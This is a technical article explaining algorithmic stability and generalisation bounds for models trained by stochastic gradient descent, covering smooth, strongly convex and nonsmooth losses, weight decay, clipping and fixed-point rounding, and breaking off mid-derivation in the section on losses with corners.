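# Algorithmic stability and generalisation bounds for models trained by stochastic gradient descent

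## Training error, test error and what stability means

A learning procedure is algorithmically stable when swapping one training example for another changes the resulting model only slightly. Learning theorists use stability to bound the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Much of the recent work concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most neural networks are trained with SGD or one of its variants.

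If no single example has much influence on the model, then the model cannot do much better on an example merely because that example was in the training set, so training error is a fair guide to test error. Bounds based on this idea need a precise definition of influence, because it can mean a change in the model's parameters or in its losses, and it can be measured for the worst possible dataset or for a typical one.

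### Risk, the generalisation gap and the SGD update

An example z is usually an input with its label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". A loss function f(w; z) scores the mistake that a model with parameters w makes on z, where w is the vector of all the model's adjustable numbers. Examples come independently from an unknown distribution, and a training set S = (z_1, …, z_n) holds n of them. Two averages of the loss matter:

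- Population risk: R(w) = E f(w; z), the expected loss on a fresh example z.
- Empirical risk: R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; z_i), the average loss on the training set.

R(w) is informally called the test error and R_S(w) the training error. The generalisation gap of the trained model is R(w) − R_S(w), so a positive gap means that the training error is lower than the test error. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) subtracts in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.

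Excess risk is the trained model's population risk minus that of the best model in the allowed set. It differs from the generalisation gap, though Hardt and Recht (2021) warn in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that some authors use the two names interchangeably. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same w has an expected gap of exactly zero, but its excess risk may be very large. Since R(w) equals R_S(w) plus the gap, a small gap is useful only if the training error is also small.

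SGD looks for parameters with a small empirical risk. From a starting vector it repeats T times the step

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇f(w_t; z_i).

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the loss on z_i rises fastest, and the step size η_t sets how far to move the opposite way. In practice, a step often averages the gradients of a small batch. There are two common ways to choose the index i. Sampling with replacement draws i uniformly from the n indices at every step. Sampling by permutation shuffles the training set and then cycles through it in that order. A pass, or epoch, is n steps, so K passes take T = Kn steps. Each example is used exactly K times under permutation but only K times on average under replacement, where a single pass misses any given example with a probability of about 37%.

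### Bounds that cover a whole class of models

Suppose someone fixes a model before looking at the data, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded numbers, the gap is below √(ln(1/p)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − p. For 50,000 examples and p = 0.01, this bound is under 0.007. The argument fails for a trained model because w depends on the same examples used to compute the average.

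The classical remedy is to ask for a bound that holds for every model in a class F at once, and so for whichever one training returns. For a finite class it is enough to add up the failure probabilities of the individual models. The result, in the form Hardt and Recht give, is a gap of at most

√((ln|F| + ln(1/p))/n),

where |F| is the number of models. The price of covering them all is the term ln|F|, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The same textbook reports on an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, ln|F| is about 36.6 million and the bound comes to about 27, for a gap that cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is vacuous: it is no smaller than the largest value the gap could take anyway. The network itself, without weight penalties or altered copies of the images, classified every training image and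 85.75% of the test images correctly, a gap of about 0.14.

The size of an infinite class is usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a class of VC dimension d, Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, quote a bound of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, that holds simultaneously for every member of the class. The VC dimension does not always track the number of parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of the sign of sin(ax), which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. But for networks with P parameters whose units output only a sign, he derives an upper limit on the VC dimension of order P log P, and the resulting bound is informative only once n reaches roughly P.

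A bound that holds for a whole class of models must cover models that the training procedure would never return. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) instead bounded the gap between training and test error for the output of one algorithm. They reasoned that the algorithm may not explore the whole space of models, and that there may be no good way to describe that space or assess its size.

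### Four ways to measure stability

Neighbouring datasets are two training sets of equal size that differ in exactly one example. Write A(S) for the parameters that algorithm A returns on S, and S^(i) for the neighbour of S in which a fresh example z'_i replaces z_i. Four measures of stability recur in the literature. For a loss with bounded gradients they run, roughly, from strongest to weakest:

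- Uniform argument stability is the largest expected distance E‖A(S) − A(S')‖ over all pairs of neighbouring datasets S and S'.
- Uniform stability is the largest expected change in loss, E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S'); z)], over all neighbouring pairs and all test points z.
- On-average model stability is the expected distance E‖A(S) − A(S^(i))‖, averaged over the position i and over datasets drawn from the data distribution.
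- On-average stability is the expected change in loss at the replacement example, E[f(A(S); z'_i) − f(A(S^(i)); z'_i)], averaged in the same way.

Uniform stability and on-average model stability are both in the middle of the order, but neither implies the other, because uniform stability concerns losses on the worst dataset and on-average model stability concerns parameters on typical datasets.

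Each expectation also covers the algorithm's random choices. By convention, both SGD runs use the same starting point and the same sequence of indices, so they stay identical until the index of the replaced example comes up. This pairing affects the expected distance between parameters but not the expected difference in loss, which is one expectation minus another, so an analyst may choose whichever pairing makes the proof easiest.

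Uniform stability requires a loss that varies gradually. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the uniform stability of a deterministic classification algorithm can only be 0 or 1, and 0 means that the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data. Stability bounds therefore usually apply to losses that vary gradually, and they bound the error rate indirectly by using such a loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss.

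### Exchanging a training example with a fresh one

If an algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter ε, the expected gap between its training error and test error is at most ε. Besides stability, the proof assumes only that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

Draw a training set S and, independently, n fresh examples z'_1, …, z'_n. The example z'_i played no part in producing A(S), so the expected population risk of A(S) is the average over i of E f(A(S); z'_i). The expected empirical risk is the average over i of E f(A(S); z_i), where z_i did play a part. Now exchange the names of z_i and z'_i. Both are independent draws from one distribution, so the exchange alters no expectation, and it turns S into S^(i):

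E f(A(S); z_i) = E f(A(S^(i)); z'_i).

Subtracting the empirical risk from the population risk gives

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[f(A(S); z'_i) − f(A(S^(i)); z'_i)].

Since S and S^(i) are neighbours, uniform stability ε means that every term on the right lies between −ε and ε, so the expected gap does too.

The argument uses only equalities until its last sentence. The right-hand side is the on-average stability, which therefore equals the expected generalisation gap. Looseness enters only when we replace the average with a worst case over datasets and test points, or with an estimate of that worst case. The result also concerns the average over training sets, so a guarantee for a single run takes further work.

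A small example shows how much uniform stability can overstate the expected gap between test and training error. Let the examples be numbers between 0 and 1 with variance σ², let w be a single number, and let the loss on an example z be ½(w − z)². The empirical risk is smallest at the mean of the examples, and one pass of SGD with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on ends at that mean. The expected gap is σ²/n. The uniform stability is 1/n − 1/(2n²), which occurs when all the examples are 1, a 0 replaces one of them, and the test point is 0. This overstates the gap almost fourfold for fair coin flips, where σ² is 1/4, and almost a hundredfold for data with a standard deviation of 0.1, because uniform stability doesn't depend on how tightly the data cluster.

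### From parameter distance to loss difference

Most proofs about SGD track the distance δ_t = ‖w_t − w'_t‖ between two runs on neighbouring datasets, and convert distance into loss at the end. The conversion uses one assumption. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its gradient with respect to the parameters never exceeds L in length. Along the straight line from w to w' the loss then changes by at most L per unit of distance, so for every z

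|f(w; z) − f(w'; z)| ≤ L‖w − w'‖.

An algorithm with uniform argument stability ρ therefore has uniform stability of at most Lρ, and on-average model stability bounds on-average stability in the same way.

The converse fails, because very different parameters can make the same predictions. For example, if a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings (a, b) = (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) define the same function but lie about 14 units apart. Relabelling the hidden units of a neural network also moves the parameter vector without changing any output. Zhao notes that losses can therefore be stable where parameters are not. Kearns and Ron note that even classifiers that disagree on many inputs may have nearly equal error rates, and that an algorithm that minimises training error may jump from one to another as examples arrive. In an argument based on parameter distance, all such movement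 counts as instability, so the method is conservative for any model with many equivalent settings.

### Smooth, convex and strongly convex losses

How fast δ_t can grow depends on the shape of the loss as a function of w. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved in parameter space:

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.

It is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, so that f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. It is μ-strongly convex if it rises above every tangent at least as fast as a parabola, which adds (μ/2)‖u − v‖² to the right-hand side of that inequality. Four functions of a single parameter show how these properties combine:

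| Loss | Convex? | Lipschitz constant L | Smoothness constant β | Strongly convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos w | no | 1 | 1 | no |
| absolute value of w | yes | 1 | none (corner at 0) | no |
| ln(1 + e^(−w)) | yes | 1 | 1/4 | no |
| w²/2, for w between −1 and 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | yes, μ = 1 |

The function ln(1 + e^(−w)) is the logistic loss, common in classification. It flattens out as w grows, so no single μ > 0 makes it strongly convex everywhere. The parabola is restricted to a bounded range because its slope grows without limit, so no finite L holds on the whole line. In general, a strongly convex loss can be Lipschitz only on a bounded set. The cosine's curvature is negative in places but never below −1. A loss with a known limit on its negative curvature is called weakly convex.

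### Where the idea came from, and the first general theorem

The first stability results in learning theory were for rules that classify a point by its nearest neighbours. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied the leave-one-out estimate, which removes each example in turn, applies the rule to the rest and tests it on the removed one. For rules that use the k nearest examples, they showed that the mean-square difference between this estimate and the true error is at most a constant divided by n, the number of training examples, whatever the data distribution. With k = 1 and n = 1,000, their bound gives a root-mean-square difference of at most about 0.08. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, showed that the probability of a large difference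 shrinks exponentially with n. Class-wide bounds are not useful for nearest-neighbour rules, which can produce arbitrarily complex classifiers.

The measured stability of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier depends greatly on the choice of test point. Removing one example changes its prediction at a random fresh point with probability at most 1/n, which is why leave-one-out works. Training error is still useless, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour and the error is therefore always zero when no two inputs coincide. On-average stability is measured at the replaced example itself, so it equals the classifier's entire test error.

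Bousquet and Elisseeff then introduced uniform stability and proved that a large family of algorithms has it. Their definition removes an example where the later literature replaces one. Replacement amounts to a removal and an addition, so it can at most double the figure. The algorithms in question minimise a regularised risk,

R_S(w) + (μ/2)‖w‖²,

whose second term penalises large parameters. For predictions linear in w and a convex, L-Lipschitz loss, their theorem gives, in this notation, a uniform stability of at most L²/(μn) under removal and hence 2L²/(μn) under replacement. The number of parameters does not appear, and may be infinite.

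The mechanism is easiest to see in Hardt and Recht's related proof for any loss that is itself μ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz. Let ŵ and ŵ' minimise the empirical risks on neighbouring datasets S and S'.

1. Strong convexity makes R_S rise away from its minimum, so R_S(ŵ') − R_S(ŵ) is at least (μ/2)‖ŵ − ŵ'‖².
2. The two empirical risks differ in a single term of weight 1/n, and ŵ' is the best choice for S'. With the Lipschitz condition this makes the same difference at most (2L/n)‖ŵ − ŵ'‖.
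3. Dividing one inequality by the other leaves ‖ŵ − ŵ'‖ ≤ 4L/(μn), and a further factor of L turns this into a uniform stability of at most 4L²/(μn).

Also using the curvature of the risk on S' halves the constant and recovers 2L²/(μn). In the example of the mean, where L = μ = 1, the theorem as stated gives a bound of 4/n. The true uniform stability is just under 1/n, and the true gap for coin flips is 1/(4n), so the bound has the right dependence on n but is sixteen times the gap.

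A strong penalty improves stability but pulls the solution towards zero. If the parameters worth considering have length at most B, setting μ = L/(B√n) keeps both the penalty and the gap at order LB/√n. With L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, μ is 0.01, the replacement form of Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is 0.02, and the penalty adds at most 0.005 to the objective.

Stability can give guarantees even where class-wide bounds fail, as in a convex problem from *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010). The model w is a point in the unit ball in d dimensions. Each example is a data point x with each coordinate hidden with probability one half, and the loss is the distance from w to x over the visible coordinates. Suppose every x is the origin, so that w = 0 is perfect. If d exceeds 2^n, then with probability above 0.63 some coordinate is hidden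 in all n examples. The unit vector along that coordinate has a training error of 0 but a population risk of 1/2. In infinitely many dimensions such a coordinate exists for every n, so no amount of data brings a class-wide bound below 1/2, and plain minimisation of the training error may return the bad vector. Adding the penalty makes the minimiser stable, and its expected gap then shrinks like 1/n for fixed μ. The class still contains vectors with a gap of 1/2, so the guarantee does not depend on limiting the size of the class.

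Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded from their theorem that an algorithm that is stable in their sense must depart markedly from minimising training error and make a fair number of training mistakes. This conflicts with current practice, where large networks often make no training mistakes. Their theorem also concerns the exact minimiser of a regularised convex objective, whereas SGD stops after T steps at a point that may not minimise any objective. Hardt and colleagues addressed this second difficulty by analysing how the parameters change at each step instead of analysing the minimiser.

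## Smooth convex losses: how far two training runs drift apart

For a loss that is convex, β-smooth and L-Lipschitz, Hardt and colleagues proved that SGD with step sizes of at most 2/β has a uniform stability of at most

(2L²/n) Σ η_t,

where the sum runs over all T steps. The bound grows with the number and size of the steps and shrinks as n grows. The number of parameters does not appear in it, and β matters only through the limit on the step size. The proof follows two runs on neighbouring datasets and uses two facts about a single step.

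### The growth of the distance, step by step

Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same sequence of indices, so δ_0 = 0. At each later step there are two possibilities:

- With probability 1 − 1/n, the index belongs to an example that the two datasets share. Both runs take a gradient step on the same function. If η_t is at most 2/β, that step is non-expansive, so δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t.
- With probability 1/n, the index belongs to the replaced example. No gradient is longer than L, so each run moves by at most η_t L, and δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + 2η_t L.

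Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/n) E δ_t + (1/n)(E δ_t + 2η_t L) = E δ_t + 2η_t L/n.

Summing over the T steps gives E δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ η_t, which bounds uniform argument stability. The Lipschitz condition then gives the theorem, with one more factor of L.

Sampling by permutation gives the same bound, because the replaced example is equally likely to occupy each position in the order. With a constant step size η, the distance after K passes is at most 2ηLK in every run, not only on average.

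SGD can travel a distance of at most L Σ η_t from its starting point in T steps, and the expected distance between the two runs is at most 2/n times this bound.

### Why a shared step cannot separate the runs

With a single parameter, the gradient of a convex loss never decreases as the parameter increases, and β-smoothness limits its change between two points to β times the distance between them. The two gradients therefore differ by h times that distance, for some h between 0 and β. A gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance by |1 − ηh|, which is at most 1 when η ≤ 2/β, so the step is non-expansive.

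In several dimensions the argument needs a stronger form of the tangent condition, which every convex and β-smooth function satisfies:

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (1/(2β))‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².

Write the inequality a second time with v and w exchanged, and add the two. The function values cancel. With g = ∇f(v) − ∇f(w), what remains is

⟨g, v − w⟩ ≥ (1/β)‖g‖²,

a property called co-coercivity. After one step from each point, the squared distance is

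‖v − w − ηg‖² = ‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨g, v − w⟩ + η²‖g‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖².

For η ≤ 2/β the subtracted term is never negative, so the distance cannot grow.

The quadratic loss f(w) = (β/2)w² shows that the step-size limit of 2/β is exact. Each step multiplies the difference between the two runs by 1 − ηβ. At η = 1/β, both runs reach the minimum in one step. At η = 2/β, each run jumps to the opposite side of the minimum, and the distance between them stays the same. At η = 3/β, the distance doubles at every step, so ten shared steps increase it 1,024-fold. Training also diverges at any step size above 2/β, so the limit excludes no useful step size for this loss. A loss with a corner has no finite β, so no step size satisfies the limit.

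### Logistic regression with 50,000 examples

With two classes labelled y = ±1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y⟨w, x⟩)). If every input x has length at most 1, this loss has the same constants as the one-parameter logistic loss, L = 1 and β = 1/4, so every step size up to 8 is non-expansive.

With a constant step size and K passes, T is Kn and the bound becomes

(2L²/n) · η · Kn = 2L²ηK.

The number of examples cancels because a larger dataset gives each example less weight per step but lengthens every pass in the same proportion. Ten passes at η = 0.1 give a bound of 2. That is too large to be useful, since a model that assigns both classes a probability of one half has a loss of only ln 2, or about 0.69, on every example.

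The bound shrinks with n only if the step size also shrinks. With η = 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 examples, the bound after ten passes is about 0.09. The logistic loss divided by ln 2 is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so an average training loss of 0.10 would guarantee an expected error rate on new data of at most (0.10 + 0.09)/0.69, or about 27%.

### Whether the growth with training time is real

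For this class of losses, the bound rises with every step because the gap between the two runs can actually grow that fast. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) shows that a linear loss attains the corresponding bound for full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradients of all n examples at each step. The same calculation works for SGD. Let w be a single number, let each example z be +1 or −1, and let the loss be −Lzw. Suppose the two datasets differ in one example, which is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Each time SGD picks that example, the distance between the runs grows by exactly 2η_t L, and all other steps leave it unchanged. At the test point z = 1, the expected difference in loss is exactly (2L²/n) Σ η_t.

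The gap between training and test error can grow just as fast. If the examples are fair coin flips, every w has a population risk of zero, and the expected training loss after T steps is −(L²/n) Σ η_t. The expected gap is therefore half the stability bound. With L = 1, ten passes at η = 0.1 give an expected gap of 1, however many examples there are.

This loss is artificial, because it has no curvature at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, built an example with a quadratic loss,

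f(w; z) = ½ wᵀAw − y⟨x, w⟩,

in which the matrix A gives the loss curvature in some directions but none along a unit vector v. The replaced example has the input v in one dataset and −v in the other, both with y = ½. The inputs of all the other examples lie in the curved directions. Whenever the replaced example comes up, one run moves by η_t/2 along v and the other by η_t/2 the opposite way. The other examples have no gradient along v, so nothing reverses the movement, and the expected distance is (1/n) Σ η_t. Far from the starting point the loss continues as a straight line, as in the Huber loss used in robust statistics, which keeps its gradients bounded. The resulting lower bound on uniform stability is

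(L/(2n)) Σ η_t.

The lower bound depends on n and the step sizes exactly as the upper bound does. L appears only once in the lower bound because the construction has a fixed scale. For L = 1, the two bounds differ by a factor of 4.

In both examples the training loss keeps falling along a straight line forever, so the runs never settle. Ordinary data may not behave this way. Zhang and colleagues remark that in practice performance on new data does not often get worse as training continues. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the parameter distance grew in proportion to T in a small logistic regression, for both SGD and full-batch gradient descent with constant steps. With decreasing steps it grew more slowly. They drew 500 examples from a breast cancer dataset, replaced one, trained with η = 0.1 and repeated the experiment 50 times.

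They also measured the change in loss directly in simulations with 2,000 artificial examples. It rose at the predicted rate at first and then levelled off, while the theoretical bound kept rising. A likely reason is that the labels were random given the inputs, so no model could fit them perfectly. The training loss therefore had a minimum with curvature around it, which draws two runs back together.

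### Weight decay and strongly convex losses

Weight decay supplies such curvature deliberately. It multiplies the parameters by 1 − ημ at each step, before subtracting the gradient:

w_{t+1} = (1 − ημ)w_t − η∇f(w_t; z_i).

This is SGD on the loss with the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² added. Taking the factor 1 − ημ outside turns the update into an ordinary gradient step of size η/(1 − ημ), followed by a shrinkage towards zero. The gradient step is non-expansive if η ≤ 2/(β + 2μ), so a step on a shared example now multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ. On the replaced example the decay acts equally on both runs, and the gradients still add at most 2ηL. Hence

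E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ) E δ_t + 2ηL/n.

The separation added at one step fades by the factor 1 − ημ at every later step. Summing the geometric series gives

E δ_T ≤ (2ηL/n)(1 + (1 − ημ) + (1 − ημ)² + …) = 2L/(μn),

and therefore a uniform stability of at most 2L²/(μn), whatever the number of steps. This equals the replacement form of the bound by Bousquet and Elisseeff for the exact minimiser of the penalised risk. SGD with weight decay therefore has the same guarantee at every moment of training, whether or not it has come near the minimum.

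In the logistic example, weight decay with μ = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.004, compared with 2 for ten passes at η = 0.1 without weight decay. The bound with weight decay becomes the smaller of the two after 1/(ημ) steps, which is 1,000 here, or a fiftieth of one pass. Weight decay changes little if it is too weak to act within the training time. Over ten passes at η = 0.1, the bound with weight decay is smaller only if μ exceeds 0.00002.

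Every μ-strongly convex loss is the sum of a convex loss and (μ/2)‖w‖², so the argument extends to all of them. To keep the gradients bounded, Hardt and colleagues move the parameters back to the nearest point of a bounded set after any step that leaves it. If the set is convex, this projection never increases the distance between two points. For a constant step size η ≤ 1/β, the bound is then again 2L²/(μn), where L is now the largest gradient norm of the whole loss within the set.

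Zhang and colleagues showed that the dependence on μ and n is also tight. They gave their quadratic loss a curvature of μ along v, where it previously had none. The replaced example still pushes the runs apart, but every step now also shrinks the gap between them. With η = 1/(2β), the uniform stability is at least 1/(16μn).

The data can also supply curvature. A linear model's squared-error loss on one example is curved only in the direction of that example's input, but the average loss over many varied inputs is curved in every direction they span. For linear models trained on such data, the same paper gives a bound on on-average stability of order 1/n that does not depend on T, even when the penalty is as small as order 1/n⁴. However, the step size must not exceed μ/(2β²r²), where r is the length of the longest input. With 50,000 examples and a penalty of order 1/n⁴, this limit is about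 10⁻¹⁹, far too small to train a model, so the theorem is useful in practice only for much larger penalties.

### Averaging, clipping and other stabilisers

Several other common practices also reduce one of the quantities in the growth argument. One is to average all the parameter vectors of a run instead of keeping the last one. With a constant step size, this roughly halves the bound, because an update late in training affects only a few of the averaged vectors. The expected distance after t steps is at most 2ηLt/n, and the mean of this bound over t = 1, …, T is ηL(T + 1)/n.

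Gradient clipping shortens every gradient longer than a chosen length c to length c. In the theorem, c replaces the factor of L that limits how far a run can move in one step. The other factor of L, which converts distance into loss, is unchanged, so the bound becomes (2Lc/n) Σ η_t. For a linear model, the gradient on an example is always a multiple of its input, so clipping amounts to using a flatter convex loss and the proof still holds. In general, the direction of the gradient changes with w, and clipping can then cause a step on the same example to move the two runs further apart, even for a convex loss.

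Dropout, which randomly sets parts of a network's computation to zero during training, raises the same difficulty. Hardt and colleagues model it as a random deletion of gradient entries and conclude that it improves all their bounds by shortening the typical step. However, their lemma covers only the length of the step and does not show that a shared step with deleted entries remains non-expansive.

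For logistic regression with L = 1 and 50,000 examples, ten passes give these bounds on the expected gap:

| Training procedure | Bound |
|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 2 |
| η = 0.1, averaging all parameter vectors | 1 |
| η = 0.1, clipping gradients to length 0.1 | 0.2 |
| η = 1/√n | 0.09 |
| η_t = 1/√t | 0.06 |
| η = 0.1, weight decay with μ = 0.01 | 0.004 |

Each of these changes also affects how well SGD fits the training data, which the table doesn't show. For example, a step size of zero would give the smallest bound, but SGD would never update the model.

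### From stability to excess risk

To account for the fit, add the optimisation error, which is the expected amount by which the training loss of the final model exceeds the lowest possible training loss. The expected population risk is then at most

(expected minimum of R_S) + (optimisation error) + (uniform stability).

The first term is at most R(w*), the population risk of the best model w*, because the minimum training loss cannot exceed the training loss of w*, which has expectation R(w*). So the excess risk is at most the sum of the other two terms.

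For the average of the SGD iterates, a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin bounds the optimisation error by D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. The first part falls as the run covers more ground. The second is the noise from using one example at a time. Adding the stability of the average, ηTL²/n, gives

D²/(2ηT) + (ηL²/2)(1 + 2T/n).

A large η helps the first term and harms the second. Hardt and colleagues balance them with η = (D/L)√(n/(T(n + 2T))), and the excess risk is then at most

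(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

This is of order 1/√n for one or more passes. The second factor is √3 after one pass and approaches √2 as T grows. With D = L = 1 and 50,000 examples, ten passes give an excess risk of at most 0.0065, at a step size of about 0.0003. For a single pass, an older argument treats each example as a fresh draw and does not need stability. Its bound is DL/√n, or 0.0045 here, which is smaller than the stability bound for any number of passes. Unlike the stability argument, it no longer applies once SGD reuses an example.

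### The price of faster optimisation

No algorithm can make both the optimisation error and the stability term small for every problem of this kind. With n examples, there are convex smooth problems on which every learning procedure has an excess risk of at least c/√n, where c depends on β and the size of the parameter set. Because optimisation error plus stability is an upper bound on excess risk, Chen and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, this sum must also be at least c/√n for any iterative algorithm after any number of steps. For strongly convex problems, the corresponding lower bound is of order 1/n.

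This turns a stability bound into a speed limit. Suppose an algorithm has stability s(T)/n and an optimisation error that does not depend on n, as is true of full-batch gradient descent. Its optimisation error must then be at least

c/√n − s(T)/n

for every n. The expression is largest at n = 4s(T)²/c², where it equals c²/(4s(T)). Gradient descent with a constant step size has s(T) proportional to T, so its error cannot fall faster than 1/T, and 1/T is indeed its known rate. SGD with steps proportional to 1/√t has a stability of order √T/n and an error of order 1/√T, again a match. For SGD with constant steps the limit of 1/T is correct but too optimistic, because the noise term ηL²/2 does not shrink with T. A method with momentum that reaches an error of 1/T² must have a worst-case stability of at least order T²/n.

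The theorem's worst problem for stability need not be its worst problem for optimisation, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that is both fast and stable on a particular dataset.

The trade-off also suggests stopping training when the stability bound has risen to the level of the remaining optimisation error. For gradient descent, this happens after a number of steps proportional to √n/η. A class-wide bound of order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters, is the same at every step, so it cannot show when to stop. In one simulation with 2,000 examples and 200 parameters, Chen and colleagues found that measured stability plus optimisation error closely followed the test error throughout training. With only 20 parameters, the optimisation error dominated and the choice of bound hardly mattered.

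Even when stopped early, full-batch gradient descent needs far more gradient computations than SGD. With a constant step size, it takes about √n steps to bring both terms down to order 1/√n, and every step uses all n gradients. For 50,000 examples, that is about 224 steps and 11 million gradients, whereas one pass of SGD reaches the same order with 50,000 gradients.

### When rounding breaks non-expansiveness

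All these results assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, Shin and Park (2026) studied models whose parameters can only be multiples of a spacing Δ. At each step the computer calculates η∇f exactly, then rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of Δ.

When the model has a single parameter, rounding barely changes the bound. Rounding preserves the order of two numbers, and the distance between the runs is always a whole multiple of Δ, so a step on an example both runs share is still non-expansive. Only a step on the replaced example can move the runs further apart, by up to 2ηL + Δ, so the uniform stability is at most (2ηL + Δ)LT/n. For the logistic example with Δ = 0.001, the bound after ten passes at η = 0.1 rises from 2 to 2.01.

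With two or more parameters, steps on shared examples can push the runs apart even though the loss is convex and smooth. In the paper's counterexample, the gradient at the starting point rounds to zero, so the first run never moves. The replaced example shifts the second run by one grid point in one coordinate. There, the shared examples have a gradient of slightly more than Δ/2 in the other coordinate, which rounds up to Δ, so the second run moves one grid point further away at every step. The second run encounters the replaced example with a probability of order T/n, and a single encounter leads to a distance of order ΔT. The uniform stability is therefore of order T²/n instead of T/n for runs of up to one pass, and a matching upper bound shows that it is no worse. In longer runs, the worst case grows in proportion to T and no longer improves with more data.

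Full-batch gradient descent is less stable, even with one parameter. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, but if the average lies next to a rounding threshold, that change shifts every update by Δ, and the runs are ΔT apart after T steps. The uniform stability is then of order T for any n, which makes the bound vacuous. The actual generalisation gap is much smaller. For examples that take only two values, Shin and Park proved that it is at most 2ηL²T/√n, and they found a problem in which it reaches order T/√n. The factor 1/√n arises because a random dataset lies exactly at the threshold with a probability of that order. SGD avoids this because most of its steps use a single example that both datasets contain, and the gradient on that example does not depend on the rest of the data.

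A common alternative is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. It removes the sharp thresholds. For SGD on convex smooth losses, the expected distance between the runs is then at most

8ηLT/n + min(1, T/n) · √(2ΔηL√d · T),

where d is the number of parameters. The second term vanishes as Δ goes to zero. For a fixed spacing it grows with d, and some dependence on d is unavoidable: in one of the paper's examples the gap after a single step already increases with the number of parameters.

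These constructions show what rounding can do to a convex problem, but not what it does to a typical one. The analysis also assumes exactly computed gradients and evenly spaced numbers, whereas floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. In addition, low-precision training often applies updates to a high-precision copy of the parameters.

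## Convex losses with corners

Support vector machines, which are standard classifiers, minimise the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩). This loss falls linearly as the margin y⟨w, x⟩ rises to 1, and is zero for larger margins. Because of the corner at 1, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues does not cover this loss at any step size.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, gave the first bounds on uniform stability for SGD on such losses. With a constant step size, the expected distance between two runs is at most of order

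L(η√T + ηT/n).

The first term arises from the corner in the loss, and after one full pass it no longer depends on n. The second term also appears for smooth losses.

### A shared example can separate the runs

The gradient of a convex loss f does not exist at a corner w, so SGD uses a subgradient, which is any vector g with f(u) ≥ f(w) + ⟨g, u − w⟩ for every u. Below, ∇f denotes the subgradient that SGD uses.

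For example, two runs that train a single parameter might be at 0.99 and 1.01, on either side of the corner in the loss for an example with x = 1 and y = 1. A step with η = 0.1 moves the first run to 1.09 and leaves the second at 1.01. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.08, although both runs used the same example.

With one parameter, the growth soon stops. The gradient of a convex loss never decreases as w increases, so a shared step can move the two runs further apart only if they pass each other. Shared steps therefore never take the distance above 2ηL unless it was already larger.

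With more parameters, the two runs can separate in more directions. Suppose there are 100 parameters and 100 examples, where example i has the loss max(0, 1 − w_i). One run starts at 0.999 in every coordinate and the other at 1.001, a distance of 0.02. After one step on each example, with η = 0.1, the first run is at 1.099 in every coordinate and the second has not moved. The distance is now 0.98, and every step increased it. The steps are perpendicular to one another, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem and the distance grows like √T. A hundred such steps in a single direction would have produced a distance of about 10.

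### The proof of the upper bound

Convexity guarantees that separation can never be faster than this. Adding the tangent inequalities for f at w and at w' gives

⟨∇f(w) − ∇f(w'), w − w'⟩ ≥ 0.

This property is called monotonicity. For a step on a shared example, let g be the difference between the two subgradients. Then

δ_{t+1}² = δ_t² − 2η⟨g, w_t − w'_t⟩ + η²‖g‖² ≤ δ_t² + 4η²L².

For smooth losses, co-coercivity made the middle term large enough to cancel the last one. Monotonicity ensures only that the middle term does not add to the bound, so the last term remains. It is at most 4η²L² because neither subgradient is longer than L. For the hinge loss it is at most η²L², since one of the two subgradients is zero whenever they differ.

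A step on the replaced example can add 2ηL to the distance itself, as before, which adds a further 4ηLδ_t to the squared distance. Let N be the number of times the replaced example comes up, and M the largest distance reached during the run. Summing the increases up to the moment when the distance is M gives

M² ≤ 4η²L²T + 4ηLNM.

Solving this quadratic inequality for M gives M ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLN. With sampling with replacement, N is T/n on average, so

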